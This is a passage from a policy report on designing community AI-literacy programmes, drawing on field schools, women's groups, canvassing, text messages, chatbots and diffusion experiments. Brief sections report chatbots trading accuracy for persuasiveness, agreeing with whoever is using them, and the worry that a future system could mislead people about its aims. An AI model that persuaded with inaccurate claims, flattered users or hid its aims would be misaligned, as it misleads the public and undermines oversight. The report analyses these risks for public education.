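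Feder and colleagues recommend shortening the field-school curriculum and concentrating on simple rules. That is good advice for anything that can be stated as a rule, but phone messages can deliver rules for less money, and a group course is worth its cost mainly because participants observe and argue.

### Women's groups and the 30% question

Much better evidence supports women's groups in South Asia and Malawi, which used a similar method to reduce deaths among mothers and newborns. A local woman with a few days' training calls a meeting, usually once a month, and leads the group through a four-phase cycle. The women first use picture cards and stories to discuss what goes wrong in pregnancy, at birth and afterwards, and choose the problems that matter most to them. They then plan solutions they can manage, carry them out and judge whether they worked. Groups in Nepal set up emergency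 funds, arranged stretchers to carry women to hospital and made clean kits for home births.

The facilitator doesn't need to be a medical expert. In Nepal she ran nine group meetings a month for a population of 7,000, according to *Strategies to increase demand for maternal health services in resource-limited settings*. The number of meetings ranged from ten in Nepal to 36 in the slums of Mumbai.

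*Women's groups practising participatory learning and action* (Prost, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) pooled seven randomised trials in Bangladesh, India, Malawi and Nepal, which covered 119,428 births. Newborn deaths were 20% lower in areas with women's groups. Deaths of mothers were 23% lower, but such deaths are rare, so the difference could be due to chance. These figures are from *The Lancet*'s 2014 correction, and larger ones from the original version still circulate.

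The trials' results differed a great deal, and the effects were larger where more women attended. In the four trials where at least 30% of pregnant women took part, newborn deaths fell by 33% and mothers' deaths by 49%. Prost and colleagues divided the trials at 30%, but they found that the effect grew steadily with the share of pregnant women who came. Attendance wasn't randomly assigned, so places where many women joined may have differed in other ways.

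Two trials in Bangladesh make attendance the more likely explanation. In the first, each group served about 1,400 people, hardly any pregnant women came, and newborn deaths barely changed. For the second, the organisers set up about one group for every 300 people. Roughly a third of pregnant women attended, and newborn deaths fell by 38%, as Edward Fottrell and colleagues reported in 2013.

Seward, Neuman and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of women's groups practising participatory learning and action*, found that the groups mostly changed practices at home births, for example by getting more birth attendants to wash their hands, and did little to move births into clinics. The women could change those practices themselves without waiting for a better health service.

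The women's groups held up better than field schools when they were expanded. *Economic evaluation of participatory learning and action with women's groups* describes a trial in eastern India in which 137 government health workers (ASHAs), each covering about 600 people, took over as facilitators. Newborn deaths were 31% lower than in the comparison areas. The state of Jharkhand then extended the groups to most of its districts, and in 2021 Nirmala Nair and colleagues found newborn deaths about a quarter lower where the groups met. That comparison was not randomised, but it is better evidence than Indonesia's field schools produced. The World Health Organization now recommends the groups, as *Participatory learning and action cycles with women's groups to prevent neonatal death* notes.

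The trials counted only pregnant women toward the 30% figure, and they are a small part of any village. The equivalent for AI is the people a particular system is about to affect. If a landlord screens 600 tenants with software, nine groups of 20 would include 30% of them, whereas including 30% of a county's 30,000 adults would take 450 groups. The tenants could go through the same cycle of listing the decisions that worry them, choosing one, asking the landlord the sheet's three questions about it, and meeting again to judge the answer.

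### Ten minutes on the doorstep

Many people never go to meetings. Deep canvassing reaches them at home, with a conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser mostly asks questions. Campaigners in Los Angeles developed it after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion without arguing, tells a story about someone the issue affects, and invites the voter to describe a similar experience before returning to the original question.

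*Science* retracted the first published trial in 2015, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found irregularities in its data. Broockman and Kalla had been planning their own study, in which 56 canvassers in Miami talked to voters about prejudice against transgender people. Other voters, chosen at random, had a conversation about recycling instead. Voters who talked about prejudice felt markedly warmer towards transgender people, and still did three months later.

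In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. In one, some canvassers made the case for including unauthorised immigrants with arguments alone, which did not change attitudes. Others used the same arguments but also exchanged stories with voters without judging them, which changed attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small, moving a typical voter from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile, but it compares well with ordinary campaigning. When the same pair pooled 49 experiments on contact with voters in American general elections, the average effect on whom people voted for was about zero.

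Visits reach few people. For the Miami study, researchers wrote to about 68,000 voters, of whom 1,825 completed the first survey and 501 came to the door.

The technique only partly suits AI literacy, because canvassers tried to move people towards a view the campaign had already chosen, and a programme for informed demand has no such view on loss of control. The programme can still borrow the order of the conversation. A peer who starts by asking "Has a computer ever made a decision about you that seemed wrong?" finds out what the resident already calls AI, whereas BRAC's teachers never found out what people called diarrhoea. The peer can then tell a true story, perhaps about a Dutch parent whom the tax office wrongly accused. But stories persuade whether or not they are typical, so she should say how common such cases are, or that nobody knows.

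### What a text message can carry

Raissa Fabregas and colleagues pooled six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda, in which three organisations texted farmers to recommend fertiliser or lime, which corrects acid soil. The researchers had purchase records for tens of thousands of farmers, so they did not have to rely on farmers' memories. The messages raised the odds that a farmer followed the advice by 22%. If 20 farmers in 100 would have bought lime anyway, the texts would raise that number to about 23.

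The effect was small and faded over time, but texts cost so little that they can still be worth sending. Repeating the message helped a little, while more detailed information, a follow-up call and different wording made no clear difference.

The advice in these experiments was settled, and the farmer could act on it with one purchase. The best AI lesson to send by text is similar: "If a relative rings and asks for money, hang up and ring them on the number you already have." Criminals send texts too, so the county should never include a link or ask for a reply, and should say so in every message. A text about loss of control, such as "Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control", can be accurate and fit on one screen, but it would be far less useful because it gives the reader nothing to do.

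### Farm advice from a chatbot

*Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, reports that in many countries one extension agent serves about 5,000 farmers, ten times the recommended number. A chatbot can answer all of them at any hour. FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, gives free advice by text, voice and video in Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It reached over 165,000 farmers between April 2024 and March 2025.

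The American equivalent is smaller and more tightly controlled. Extension Foundation's *ExtensionBot* describes a chatbot that answers only from material that state extension services have published. The chatbot gives references and directs people to their local office. The Foundation has spent at most $180,000 a year on it, and it handled over 60,000 conversations between May 2024 and April 2025, so each conversation cost at most about $3.

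BRAC's visits cost 72 cents per household, though that was in the 1980s and at Bangladeshi wages. A chatbot with few users is therefore not especially cheap. But most of its cost is probably fixed, so the price might fall well below a dollar with ten times as many conversations. Neither set of figures measures whether the advice was right or anyone followed it.

Davis and colleagues held discussions with about 30 extension officers from seven African countries to find out what a chatbot would have to copy. The officers described drinking tea with farmers, saying a prayer or joining a dance before discussing crops. When a farmer described a problem badly, they asked questions until they understood it. A chatbot can learn to ask more questions, but it has more trouble helping people who never think to consult it. On AI, that may be most people, since few know which decisions software makes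 about them.

Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue in *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter* that farmers should help design these tools, which requires some understanding of how they work. A county could follow that advice by having residents write the questions it uses to test its chatbot.

### How far chatbots persuade

Several large experiments show that a conversation with an AI model can change political opinions. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults each discuss one of 707 political questions with one of 19 models. The conversations moved opinions 40% to 50% further than a short written message, and more than a third of the change remained a month later. Tailoring the conversation to the person added little.

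Instructing the models to fill their answers with facts and evidence did the most to make them persuasive, but it also made the answers less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots shifted American voters by up to about four points on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten. In all three countries, they made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-wing candidate. A chatbot can therefore be less accurate when arguing for one side, even if no one asked it to be, and the same could happen with the two camps on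 AI risk.

A chatbot's effect on people's beliefs depends heavily on its instructions. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories that people believed. Belief fell by about a fifth and stayed lower for two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. In early 2026 Costello and another team reported that a chatbot told to argue for a conspiracy theory people were unsure about raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading the theories.

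AI companies have since replaced the models used in all these experiments, and nothing suggests that the new ones are less persuasive. People talking to a chatbot cannot see its instructions, and an answer that sounds sincere and includes many figures is no evidence that those instructions were good.

### An AI system explaining the risks of AI

A county chatbot for questions about AI would run on a model from a company with a financial interest in the answers. That alone doesn't disqualify it, because surgeons also explain the risks of operations they are paid to perform. But a patient can ask another surgeon, and a surgeon is a named person who can lose their licence. The company can change its model overnight, and the county may not notice that the answers about AI risk have changed.

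Chatbots also tend to agree with whoever is using them. A frightened resident may come away more frightened, and a sceptical one more dismissive, even though each found the conversation reasonable. Established facts limit this effect on settled subjects, but experts disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, so a chatbot can cite respectable opinion in support of either reaction.

Asking a chatbot about loss of control raises a circular problem, because part of the worry is that a future system might mislead people about its aims. A trustworthy system and a deceptive one would both answer that there is nothing to fear, so that answer is no evidence either way. An alarming answer isn't evidence either, since the model may only be repeating what people have written.

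Banning chatbots from the programme would still be a mistake. They are patient, private and available in languages that nobody at the library speaks, and some people will ask a machine what they would be embarrassed to ask a neighbour. The county could divide the work as follows:

- The chatbot answers practical questions, such as which office handles a complaint, from text that a named person has approved.
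- On any disputed question it shows the current county sheet word for word and gives the number of a person to ring.
- It never has the job of changing anyone's opinion, and its instructions are public.
- Each month the sheet's owner puts the same 20 questions to it, some in a worried tone and some in a scornful one, and the two researchers who checked the sheet compare the answers.

A chatbot is also the best demonstration the programme has. A peer can ask it, in front of a group, about something they all know, such as the history of their town, and let the group find the mistakes. Health workers who trusted a machine because it was a machine would learn more from this than from a warning. If the answer has no mistakes, the peer should say so and ask how someone from outside the town could have known that.

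### Matching the method to the aim

The trial evidence that discussion teaches better than lecturing is thinner than supporters of discussion suggest. Waddington and White found too little evidence to say whether farmers learned more from a participatory school than from "chalk and talk". The strongest support comes from the women's groups, which did more than talk, and from Kalla and Broockman's canvassers, whose arguments failed without an exchange of stories.

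The case for discussion on AI rests more on the nature of the subject. A message can deliver settled advice, but when experts disagree, people need to hear the disagreement and try out their own view on someone who doesn't share it. When the facts change every few months, a group that meets again can correct what it learned, whereas an old text message stays on the phone after it is out of date. Discussion also lets programme staff find out what people have misunderstood and what they know that the staff don't. Citizens' assemblies take this much further, as a later section explains.

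So an AI programme should use the cheap methods to teach the settled lessons and bring people to the discussions, where peers should spend most of their hours. The costs in the table come from farming and health, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI programme would pay.

| Aim | Method | Time per person | Cost elsewhere | What discussion adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn one safe habit, such as ringing back | Text message, repeated | Seconds | Under $1 (radio in Bolivia) | Little, beyond agreeing the habit with relatives |
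| Find the right office or form | Chatbot limited to approved text, plus a telephone line | Minutes | Up to $3 a conversation (ExtensionBot) | A person can notice that the resident is asking the wrong question |
| Recognise which decisions involve AI | Visit, or a talk at the library desk | 10 to 25 minutes | 72 cents a household (BRAC, 1980s) | The resident's own case shows what she already understands |
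| Weigh a disputed risk, such as loss of control | Group meeting with the current county sheet | One or two hours, repeated when the sheet changes | $26 (workshops in Bolivia) | People hear neighbours disagree, and the group can correct old information |
| Get a local decision explained or changed | Cycle of meetings on the women's group model | Ten or more meetings | Cost-effective by World Health Organization standards | The group chooses the problem and judges the reply |
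| Prepare peers and committee members | Course on the field school model | 24 to 60 hours | $20 to $40 (most field schools) | Members practise defending a decision before they have to do it in public |

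## Getting knowledge to spread beyond the people taught

Most of the county's 30,000 adults will never take a course. Unless people who have taken one talk to them, they will get no more than a text message or a chatbot's answer. Extension programs have relied on people passing on what they learn since Knapp's first demonstration farm, and economists have since tested when this works. In several trials, the knowledge did not spread beyond the first people who received it, and in another it spread but discouraged people.

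### One informed friend or two

One contact is enough to pass on some things, such as news that a factory is hiring. Researchers call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, most people act only after hearing from two or more informed people.

The small network below illustrates the difference. It follows an example in Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* The numbers stand for eight colleagues, and a line joins any two who talk to each other. A programme teaches colleagues 5 and 8, the seeds.

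```
1            4      7
| \        /   \  / |
|   3 --- 5 --- 6   |
| /               \ |
2                   8
```

Suppose first that one informed contact is enough for a person to learn something. If 5 and 8 are taught, then in the first round 5 tells 3, 4 and 6, and 8 tells 6 and 7. In the second round, 3 tells 1 and 2, and everyone knows. The choice of whom to teach matters little here, because all 28 possible pairs eventually reach everyone, 19 of them within two rounds.

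Now suppose that each person needs to hear from two others to be convinced. In the first round, only colleague 6 hears from two, 5 and 8. By the second, 4 has heard from 5 and 6, and 7 has heard from 6 and 8. The process stops there, because 3 has heard only from 5, and the only other people who could tell 3 are 1 and 2, who can't be convinced without 3.

Three of the six untaught colleagues never learn, and teaching a different pair would not reach more people. Eleven of the 28 possible pairs, such as 3 and 8, convince nobody else. Teaching colleague 1 as well would reach everyone, because 3 would then hear from 1 and 5, and 2 from 1 and 3. But only 8 of the 56 possible trios reach everyone, so teaching a poorly placed third person may add little.

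Beaman and colleagues explain why people might need two informed contacts. Learning a new method takes effort, and asking about it can be embarrassing, so someone who expects to hear too little to change her mind doesn't bother to ask. People need more contacts when the likely benefit is small or when each person's experience is an unreliable guide. Both are true of much of what a programme would teach about AI risk.

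### Two farmers in each of 200 villages

Beaman and colleagues tested this in Malawi with pit planting, the technique from the trial of peer farmers. In 200 villages, extension agents trained exactly two seed farmers. Researchers had already asked most households whom they consulted about farming, so they could map who talked to whom. A lottery then decided how each village's two seeds would be chosen, with 50 villages for each method:

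- The agent picked two farmers as usual.
- A computer picked the pair that would spread the technique furthest if one contact were enough. It usually chose one well-connected farmer and one on the edge of the network.
- A computer picked the best pair on the assumption that most farmers needed two contacts. Both were usually well connected, and they often knew the same people.
- A computer made the same assumption but used only a map of where people lived. It tended to pick poorer farmers with few connections.

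The table gives results after three years, for farmers other than the seeds.

| How the seeds were chosen | Villages where anyone else adopted | Farmers who adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's usual choice | 54% | 7.5% |
| One central, one on the edge | 73% | 8.1% |
| Both central | 85% | 11% |
| Map of homes | 73% | 8.8% |

The technique did not spread at all in about 45% of the villages where agents chose whom to train as usual. The surveys covered about 30 households in each village, so they may have missed an occasional adopter. The third-year gap between 11% and 7.5% could be due to chance, partly because that year's survey covered only 141 villages. The second-year gap, between 7.4% and 3.8%, was about the same size but is unlikely to be due to chance.

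The most direct evidence that people need two contacts comes from farmers who knew both seed farmers. After a year they were 8 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers who knew neither, while farmers who knew only one were no more likely. In the second year, knowing both raised adoption by 3.9 points and knowing one raised it by 1.2, but that difference could be due to chance. Beaman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-connected pair might work better for other reasons.

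The spread was also slow. Even the best method took three years to reach one farmer in nine, and the county sheet goes out of date much sooner than that.

### Asking who the gossips are

Mapping who talks to whom in a village costs too much for an ordinary programme. In *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) instead asked villagers who was good at spreading news. In 213 villages in Karnataka, in southern India, they told three or five households about a free telephone raffle in which every caller would win cash or a phone. They told people named by other villagers in a third of the villages, respected elders in another third, and randomly chosen households in the rest.

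Villages made an average of 11.7 calls when gossips were told the news, 8.1 when random households were and 6.9 when elders were. Telling gossips clearly led to more calls than telling elders, but the difference between gossips and random households could be due to chance. Some of the random households and elders were also gossips. Villages where at least one gossip heard the news first made 65% more calls than villages where none did, according to J-PAL's *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India*.

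A raffle is trivial, so the researchers repeated the test with vaccination in 521 villages in Haryana, in northern India. They asked six people in each village to spread the word about a monthly vaccination camp, and texted and called them every month for a year. In some villages the six were gossips, in others they were people whom villagers trusted, in others gossips who were also trusted, and in others randomly chosen heads of household.

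The paper's abstract reports 22% more vaccinated children in the gossip villages than in villages with random seeds, while J-PAL reports 27%. Both figures are for the number of children who got at least one vaccine at a monthly camp. The results support 27%, since an average camp drew 18.1 children with random seeds and 4.9 more with gossips. The paper doesn't show how the 22% was calculated, and it may be left over from an earlier draft. Either way, the estimate is imprecise, and the true gain could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

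Trusted people brought in 1.8 more children per camp and trusted gossips 2.4 more. Neither gain is clearly different from zero or from the gossips' 4.9, so asking for trustworthy people had no measurable benefit, even for a decision about a child's health. Texting reminders to a third or two-thirds of the families who had already come to a camp also had no clear effect on attendance.

Villagers can name good gossips without knowing who talks to whom. In similar villages, nearly half of people could not guess whether two of their neighbours were connected, but anyone can notice whose news keeps reaching them. Banerjee and colleagues define a person's *diffusion centrality* as the expected number of times others hear a piece of news that starts with that person, over a set number of rounds of conversation. They prove that if news travels well enough, people who count whose news they hear will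 rank everyone correctly by diffusion centrality.

Job titles are a poor substitute for nominations. In 33 villages, about nine in ten of the shopkeepers, teachers and self-help group leaders received none. But Banerjee and colleagues tested nomination only in communities of around a thousand people, and where a community is divided, people tend to name someone from their own side. Only 13% of the nominated gossips in Haryana were women, though that was twice the share among the randomly chosen heads of household.

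### When telling everyone silenced questions

The experiment most similar to explaining AI policy to the public took place in India during a currency crisis. On 8 November 2016, the government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, 86% of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. People had until 30 December to deposit their old notes, and the government changed the rules more than fifty times in seven weeks. Almost everyone had heard of the policy, but many were confused about it. About 15% of villagers surveyed wrongly thought the ten-rupee coin was also being withdrawn.

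Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2023), in *When Less Is More*, handed out pamphlets of official rules in 225 villages in the state of Odisha. They varied three things at random:

- **Who got the pamphlet.** Either every household in the hamlet did, or only five that neighbours had named as good at spreading information.
- **Who knew about it.** In some villages the pamphlet noted that every household had received one, or a notice told everyone which five had. In others the researchers didn't mention anyone else.
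- **How much it said.** The pamphlet contained either 2 facts or 24.

About three days later, surveyors asked villagers how many people they had discussed the policy with and tested them on 34 facts. They also offered a choice between an old 500-rupee note, which banks would still accept, and a promise of 200 rupees in cash or lentils within days. Anyone who understood the rules had good reason to take the note, because it was worth 300 rupees more, about a day and a half's wages, and the nearest bank was typically 20 minutes' walk away.

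| Who got the pamphlet | People talked to | Facts correct | Chose the 500-rupee note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five households, not announced | 0.6 | 57% | 6% |
| Five households, announced | 1.3 | 60% | 11% |
| Every household, not announced | 1.3 | 59% | 13% |
| Every household, announced | 0.5 | 57% | 7% |

Publicly telling every household led to 61% fewer conversations than publicly telling only five. Villagers also knew slightly less and chose the note less often, although about ten times as many households had received the information. The fall in conversations is statistically solid, but the evidence for the other two differences is weaker, and they could be due to chance. Telling every household without announcing it worked about as well as publicly telling five.

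Banerjee and colleagues think embarrassment explains the pattern. Nobody looks foolish for asking the only five households that have the pamphlet about it, but if everyone knows you got one, asking shows that you didn't understand it. In later interviews with 102 villagers in Karnataka, 85% said they had held back from asking about the policy for fear of being judged. One feared that people would say, "Were you sleeping till now?"

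Two other results fit this explanation. Announcing that everyone had the pamphlet cut conversations by 1.4 per person when it contained two facts, but by about 0.3 when it was long and people could admit to finding it hard. The people most likely to understand the rules also cut back most on conversations, so those who still asked stood out as confused. Banerjee and colleagues accept that people may also not have bothered to pass on news they thought everyone had, but doubt that this explains everything.

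The researchers planned and ran the experiment in under two months, and in 16 villages their staff went to the wrong hamlet, though correcting for this barely changed the results. People who got the longer pamphlets were no better informed than those who got the short ones, which is another reason to keep the county sheet to a few points.

### Lessons that stayed put, and one that put people off

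Farmer field schools were supposed to pay for themselves through graduates who taught their neighbours. Feder and colleagues surveyed farmers in Indonesia and found no significant benefit for those who lived near graduates. In a later paper on the same households, they reported that graduates had learned a modest amount about pests but found no measurable learning among their neighbours.

This is probably because a graduate can tell a neighbour a rule, such as not spraying early in the season, but can't easily pass on the skill of judging what a field needs, which took her a season to learn. An AI course built on the same method would probably have the same problem. Its graduates might tell colleagues to ring a caller back before sending money, but they could not pass on the skill of catching a chatbot's mistakes, which they had practised for twelve weeks.

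In Kenya, news did spread, but it discouraged people from taking pills against intestinal worms. A charity gave the pills free to children at 75 schools, starting with 25 schools in 1998, 25 more in 1999 and the last 25 in 2001. For *The Illusion of Sustainability*, Kremer and Miguel asked parents in 2001 which friends and relatives they talked to, and which schools those people's children attended. Children whose parents knew more families at the early schools were less likely to take the pills, and their parents were more likely to call the pills "not effective".

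The deworming pills worked, but about three-quarters of the benefit went to other people, because treated children spread fewer worms. Families saw their own children improve only gradually, while side effects such as stomach ache came within a day. Parents with more schooling started with the highest hopes and lost enthusiasm fastest. The programme's lessons on preventing worms did not change children's behaviour.

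People had apparently passed on an accurate account of what the pills did for them. The same could happen with AI oversight, since much of its benefit also goes to others. A warehouse worker who spends three evenings learning to question the scheduling software, and gets no reply from the manager, will tell colleagues so. A programme can't prevent this by training better messengers, and it shouldn't try, since the worker's account is accurate. It can instead start with a question the employer or council has already agreed to answer.

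### How many people to teach in one place

How many people to teach depends on whether hearing from one informed colleague is enough. Beaman and colleagues suggest that it may be enough for clear facts, such as how to enrol in a welfare scheme, which can spread by simple contagion. Which phone number to ring about an automated decision is a fact of this kind. Persuading someone to question a manager about monitoring software, or to weigh a disputed risk, is probably closer to pit planting, where people may need to hear from more than one informed contact.

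Consider a workplace of 50 where each person regularly talks to ten colleagues. If the programme picks people to teach at random, and contacts are random too, simple probability gives the share of untaught staff who know someone it taught:

| People taught | Know at least one | Know at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 4% |
| 5 | 70% | 27% |
| 10 | 92% | 66% |

These figures are only a guide, because real contacts cluster by shift and friendship and the figures ignore later rounds of conversation. But they show why a programme that has 20 places and hopes to change what people do should give ten each to two workplaces rather than one each to 20. Five is a reasonable minimum for a group of about 50, and matches the number of seeds in Odisha. A congregation of 200 is usually several such groups, so the programme should teach enough people in one circle, such as the choir or the young parents,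 before starting on the next.

An organiser can choose them by asking roughly 15 members, "If we wanted everyone here to hear about something, whom should we tell?", rather than relying on the manager or the minister to choose. She should put the question separately to each shift or language group and include women in each list. Once people have taken the course, she should announce who they are and invite questions, since announcing the five households in Odisha doubled the number of conversations.

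Gossips are good at spreading news, but nobody has tested whether they describe a disagreement between experts accurately. So they should repeat the county sheet's three questions and telephone number, and bring anyone who wants to hear the experts' arguments to a meeting.

A broadcast, such as a letter, text or radio announcement, is better in some cases:

- The message is urgent, such as a warning about a new voice-cloning scam or a correction to a dangerous mistake. Word of mouth is too slow and may miss people.
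- The message is a single step, a date or a telephone number.
- It will soon be out of date. Messages that take years to spread should be ones that stay true for years.
- People have few contacts with each other, as among home carers or delivery drivers.

The wording of a broadcast also matters, because a letter that opens with "As everyone now knows" would discourage the questions that the programme wants. A county could write to every household without mentioning how many others had received the letter, as the quieter pamphlets in Odisha did, and still publish its plans as usual. The letter could also name people to ask and say that most residents find the subject confusing. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but a county could do so cheaply by randomly assigning each street one of two versions of the letter and counting the calls from each group.

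## Turning knowledge into a say over AI

Suppose a county's courses work, and most of a large landlord's tenants now know that software screens their applications. The software stays the same unless the tenants also expect something better, act together, reach someone who can change it and get an answer. Researchers have tested these steps in programmes involving clinics and elections in poorer countries, and most of the programmes stalled at one of them.

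### Patients and clinics in Uganda

In 2004 about half the staff of a typical rural clinic in Uganda were absent on any given day, and patients waited more than two hours. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) tested whether patients could change this. The researchers picked 25 of 50 clinics by lottery. Local organisations gave residents near each of these clinics a report card on its performance, then held meetings where residents and staff agreed a plan.

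A year later, residents were monitoring the staff more closely and the clinics were treating 20% more outpatients. Deaths of children under five were 33% lower than around the other clinics, or 26% lower according to a later paper. That paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017), reported that deaths were still 23% lower more than four years after the programme began, with little follow-up in between.

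The same team tried a cheaper version at 13 other clinics, with meetings but no report card, and found little effect after two years. Both versions produced plans with about the same number of actions, but residents without the report card mostly asked for things that only outsiders could supply, such as more money from higher authorities. Residents who had it dealt with absent staff, opening hours and waiting times. Residents who meet to discuss AI in general will probably end by asking Congress to do something, but if they know how many people won appeals against the county's software last year, they can ask county officials to explain that number.

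A much larger trial later failed to repeat the main result. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) studied 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households in a programme that charities began in 2014 and modelled closely on the first one. The average community meeting drew about 100 people, and organisers returned every six months.

After 20 months, residents were no more likely to monitor clinic staff or put pressure on them, they used the clinics no more than before, and just as many children died. Care did improve slightly, as clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines and patients were a little more satisfied.

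The most likely reason for the different results is that child mortality in Uganda had fallen. Nationally, 117 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five when the first trial began, compared with 59 when the second did. Getting more families to clinics saves more lives when many children are dying because they aren't taken to one. In the larger trial, deaths fell in the areas where they had been most common. Raffler and colleagues also compared six trials of this kind, and the clearest falls in deaths came in the two countries with the highest child mortality, Uganda in 2004 and Sierra Leone in 2012. Six trials are too few to be sure, and the places differed in other ways.

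Chance may also have played a part, because the first trial had only 25 clinics in each group. The four-year follow-up doesn't rule that out, because it studied the same clinics.

Raffler and colleagues also point out that patients had no way to punish bad staff. This was equally true in 2004, so it can't explain why the trials differed, but it may explain why residents are so hard to mobilise. Care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials, who can discipline staff, came to the meetings. The officials decided for themselves whether to come, so this is only a hint that staff worried more about their superiors than about their patients.

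According to *Does Performance Pay Enhance Social Accountability* (2025), most programmes like these give communities no control over anyone's pay or job. But a Kenyan programme trained parents to assess teachers on short contracts and gave the parents a say in whether to renew those contracts, and the pupils learned more. A county's software usually comes with a contract too, and residents have the most leverage in the months before renewal.

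### Expecting more in Mali

People may not complain if they think nothing better is possible. In rural Mali in 2011, more than a third of people surveyed did not know that their local council had money to invest, and about half wrongly believed that it couldn't afford even a well. In *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?*, Gottlieb (2012) used 95 communes (local districts of about 13,000 people) to test a civics course meant to correct these misunderstandings.

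In 32 communes, chosen by lottery, about 30 people in each of up to six villages attended two three-hour sessions on what the council was responsible for and what it could afford. People in another 32 communes also attended a third session, which compared their council with others. The remaining 31 communes had no course. Three months later, interviewers questioned 5,560 people, most of whom had not attended.

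The course seems to have made people judge politicians more on their record. Interviewers described two imaginary candidates and sometimes gave one of them the respondent's surname, to suggest that they were related. This raised that candidate's support from 26% to 38% in communes without a course, but made no difference in communes that had the longer course.

Expectations rose only where no party held a majority on the council. Where one party dominated, the course may have lowered them, perhaps because people learned what the council could do and knew that they couldn't vote it out. Gottlieb had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence. The longer course also had more effect on people's stated voting plans in communes where most villages had taken part, which fits the idea that people act when they expect others to.

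These elections were hypothetical. The only evidence of real behaviour comes from town hall meetings that a German aid agency paid for in about a third of the communes. *Greater Expectations* (Gottlieb, 2015) reports that villagers from communes that had the course were more likely to challenge their leaders at these meetings. Councils in those communes appeared to hold fewer public meetings afterwards, which may mean the leaders reacted badly.

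The course also widened the gap between men and women in public life. A separate paper, *Why women participate less in civic activity* (Gottlieb, 2014), found that men became more active and women less active, although the women had learned a great deal. Women described open or implied threats from male relatives and village elders. The course had drawn attention to public activity, which made it riskier for women to be seen taking part. An AI programme could do the same to warehouse workers on temporary contracts, who risk more than permanent staff if a manager sees them asking about the monitoring software.

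### Telling voters how politicians performed

A cheaper approach is to tell voters how their representatives have performed and let them draw their own conclusions. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pooled six trials of this approach in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda, with about 24,000 observations. The teams agreed beforehand how to analyse the results and promised to publish them whatever they were.

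In the two months before an election, each team privately gave voters accurate information about a politician or party by leaflet, text message or video. Some of it covered missing money, and some covered public services or work in parliament. The information was new to most people, since voters' earlier beliefs bore almost no relation to the facts.

The information made almost no difference to how people voted. Support for the incumbent changed by less than one percentage point on average, whether the news was better or worse than voters had expected, and turnout barely moved. The trials were large enough to detect a change of about five percentage points. The information did not even change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty or effort.

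Three of the teams also gave the information in public. Good news then raised support for incumbents, though most of that effect came from one trial, and bad news still had no effect. The Malian course may have done better because it lasted at least six hours or because people could discuss it. But Gottlieb could not measure real votes, and the course might not have changed them.

A leaflet that rated local candidates on AI would therefore probably achieve nothing, and it could cost the programme its reputation for neutrality.

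### Three million people discussing farm policy

The US Department of Agriculture once used extension for something close to democratic oversight. M. L. Wilson, a former county agent who became a senior official there in the 1930s, thought extension had taught farmers to grow more without asking them what farm policy was for. From 1935 the Department and the state extension services organised discussion groups of neighbours, who met in schools, churches and homes, usually over the winter.

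The Department trained local people to lead the groups and printed short guides that set out competing views without recommending any. One guide was titled *Is Increased Efficiency in Farming Always a Good Thing?* Another discussed what part the farmers of the county should take in making national policy. Historians estimate that about three million people took part, a figure that must rest largely on the organisers' own counts.

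The extension agents needed training too, since their job had been to give answers. The Department ran "schools of philosophy" for them, typically lasting four days. Philosophers, historians and economists who disagreed with each other gave lectures, which the agents then discussed in small groups. Tens of thousands of agents and other rural leaders attended. An AI programme could run similar training for its messengers, who have to lead discussions on questions nobody can answer.

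In 1938 the Department and the land-grant colleges added county planning committees. Farmers held most of the seats, alongside the county agent and officials from federal farm agencies. The committees mapped the county's land, decided what was wrong and recommended what the agencies should do. By 1942 about two-thirds of American counties had committees, with around 200,000 members in total. For the first time, farmers who had discussed policy could take their conclusions to a regular meeting with the officials who carried out that policy.

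Many people had little or no voice in the planning. In the South, the organisers ran separate discussion groups and schools for Black people, and the planning committees were overwhelmingly white. Agents tended to pick established landowners for the committees, so tenants, sharecroppers and labourers had little say over plans for the land they worked. Women also held few of the seats.

The committees could only recommend, and they depended on Congress for money. They competed with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the biggest farm lobby, which had close ties to extension and expected to speak for farmers itself. In 1942, with the country at war, Congress stopped the funding. The discussion work faded over the next few years. In 1946 Congress cut back the Department's research bureau, which had run the planning, partly because its frank report on race relations in a Mississippi county had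 angered Southern members.

Nobody tested any of this in a trial, so we can't say how far the discussions changed policy. But the way the committees ended shows the danger of needing funds and permission from people the discussions may annoy. An AI programme would be safer if a council wrote the right to be heard into its rules, so that ending that right took a public vote.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

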